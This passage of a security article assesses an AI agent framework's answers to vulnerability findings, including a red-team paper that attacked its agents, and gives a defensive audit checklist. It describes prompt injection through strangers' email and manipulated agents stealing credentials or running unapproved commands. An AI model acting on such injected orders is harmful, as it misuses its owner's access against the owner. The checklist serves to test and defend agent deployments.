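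But the project judges these reports against its own trust model, which excludes reports of prompt injection alone. A report can be invalid by that standard and still describe a problem that would hurt an owner whose agent reads strangers' mail. The project also published 535 advisories in the same period, nearly five a day. Some of that volume is due to the attention OpenClaw gets.

Steinberger's main example is *Agents of Chaos*, a February paper in which twenty researchers attacked six OpenClaw agents for two weeks. He objects that they disabled the guardrails, gave the agents broad shell access, used no sandbox, and then presented the results as normal. His objection is fair about the guardrails but less convincing about the shell access and the lack of a sandbox, because an ordinary installation also lets the agent run shell commands and runs them outside a sandbox unless the owner turns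 one on.

The reply answers some findings much better than others:

| Finding | How far the reply answers it |
| --- | --- |
| Control pages on the internet | Mostly, since owners had to change the default. Not for container images, which listen on every network |
| The reverse-proxy flaw | Hardly at all. The visitor was a stranger, and the owner had only left a setting empty |
| The link that sent the token elsewhere | Not at all. It worked on local installations and needed no unsafe setting |
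| Plaintext credentials | Partly. One trusted person doesn't need protection from other users, but does need it from malware and a manipulated agent |
| The token in the web address | Partly. It was the owner's own browser, but the Mac app put the token there without being asked |
| One token that permits everything | Well for one person, poorly for a team |
| Commands without approval | Well for the owner's own orders, but not for orders hidden in a stranger's email |
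| Replaced tokens that still worked | Not at all. Owners replace a token because somebody they don't trust may have it |

The reply is also getting weaker as the product changes. Version 2.0 added shared cloud sessions, and the project has since announced a multiplayer mode and OpenClaw Enterprise, a platform for "persistent agents in sensitive environments". Trusted colleagues leave, change jobs or have their accounts stolen, so a design that gives everyone on the gateway much the same power will be harder to defend in a company than on Steinberger's Mac.

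### An audit sheet for any framework

The same six questions work for other frameworks. As with the login tests, it's best to use a copy with a harmless agent, but these tests also call for test accounts. Judging by its documentation, an ordinary installation of OpenClaw in late 2026 should pass the network and login tests, but would probably fail those on plaintext credentials and checking actions until the owner changed the defaults.

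A model's refusal doesn't count as a pass in any of these tests. If the model declines to make a forbidden call, the owner should make the same call directly through the tool.

| Question | Test | Passing result | What failure means |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What listens? | Scan the server's public address from another network | Only the ports the owner meant to open | Strangers can reach the interface, so everything depends on its login |
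| Who may call it? | Send a request without a token from outside, from the server itself and through any proxy | No connection, 401 or 403 each time, while the right token works | Anyone who can connect can give orders. Take the interface offline and replace every credential |
| Does the login fail closed? | Remove the login setting and restart | The program won't start, or refuses everyone | One lost setting opens the agent to strangers without warning |
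| Where do credentials lie? | Store a made-up token as a credential, use the agent for a while, then search everything its account can read, including databases and transcripts | The token doesn't appear | A manipulated agent or a malicious library can copy the real credentials |
| What do they permit? | With each credential, try a harmless action just outside the agent's job | 403 | A thief can do the same, so ask the service for a narrower credential |
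| Who checks actions? | Make a harmless call that the policy forbids, then try to change the policy from the agent's account | Something outside the model blocks both attempts and logs them | The model's own judgment is the only limit on what the agent does |
| Does revocation work? | Replace a token while a session is open and a long task is running, then try the old token | The old token gets a 401, and the session and the task lose their access | An intruder can stay after the owner thinks they're gone. Restart the program and test again |
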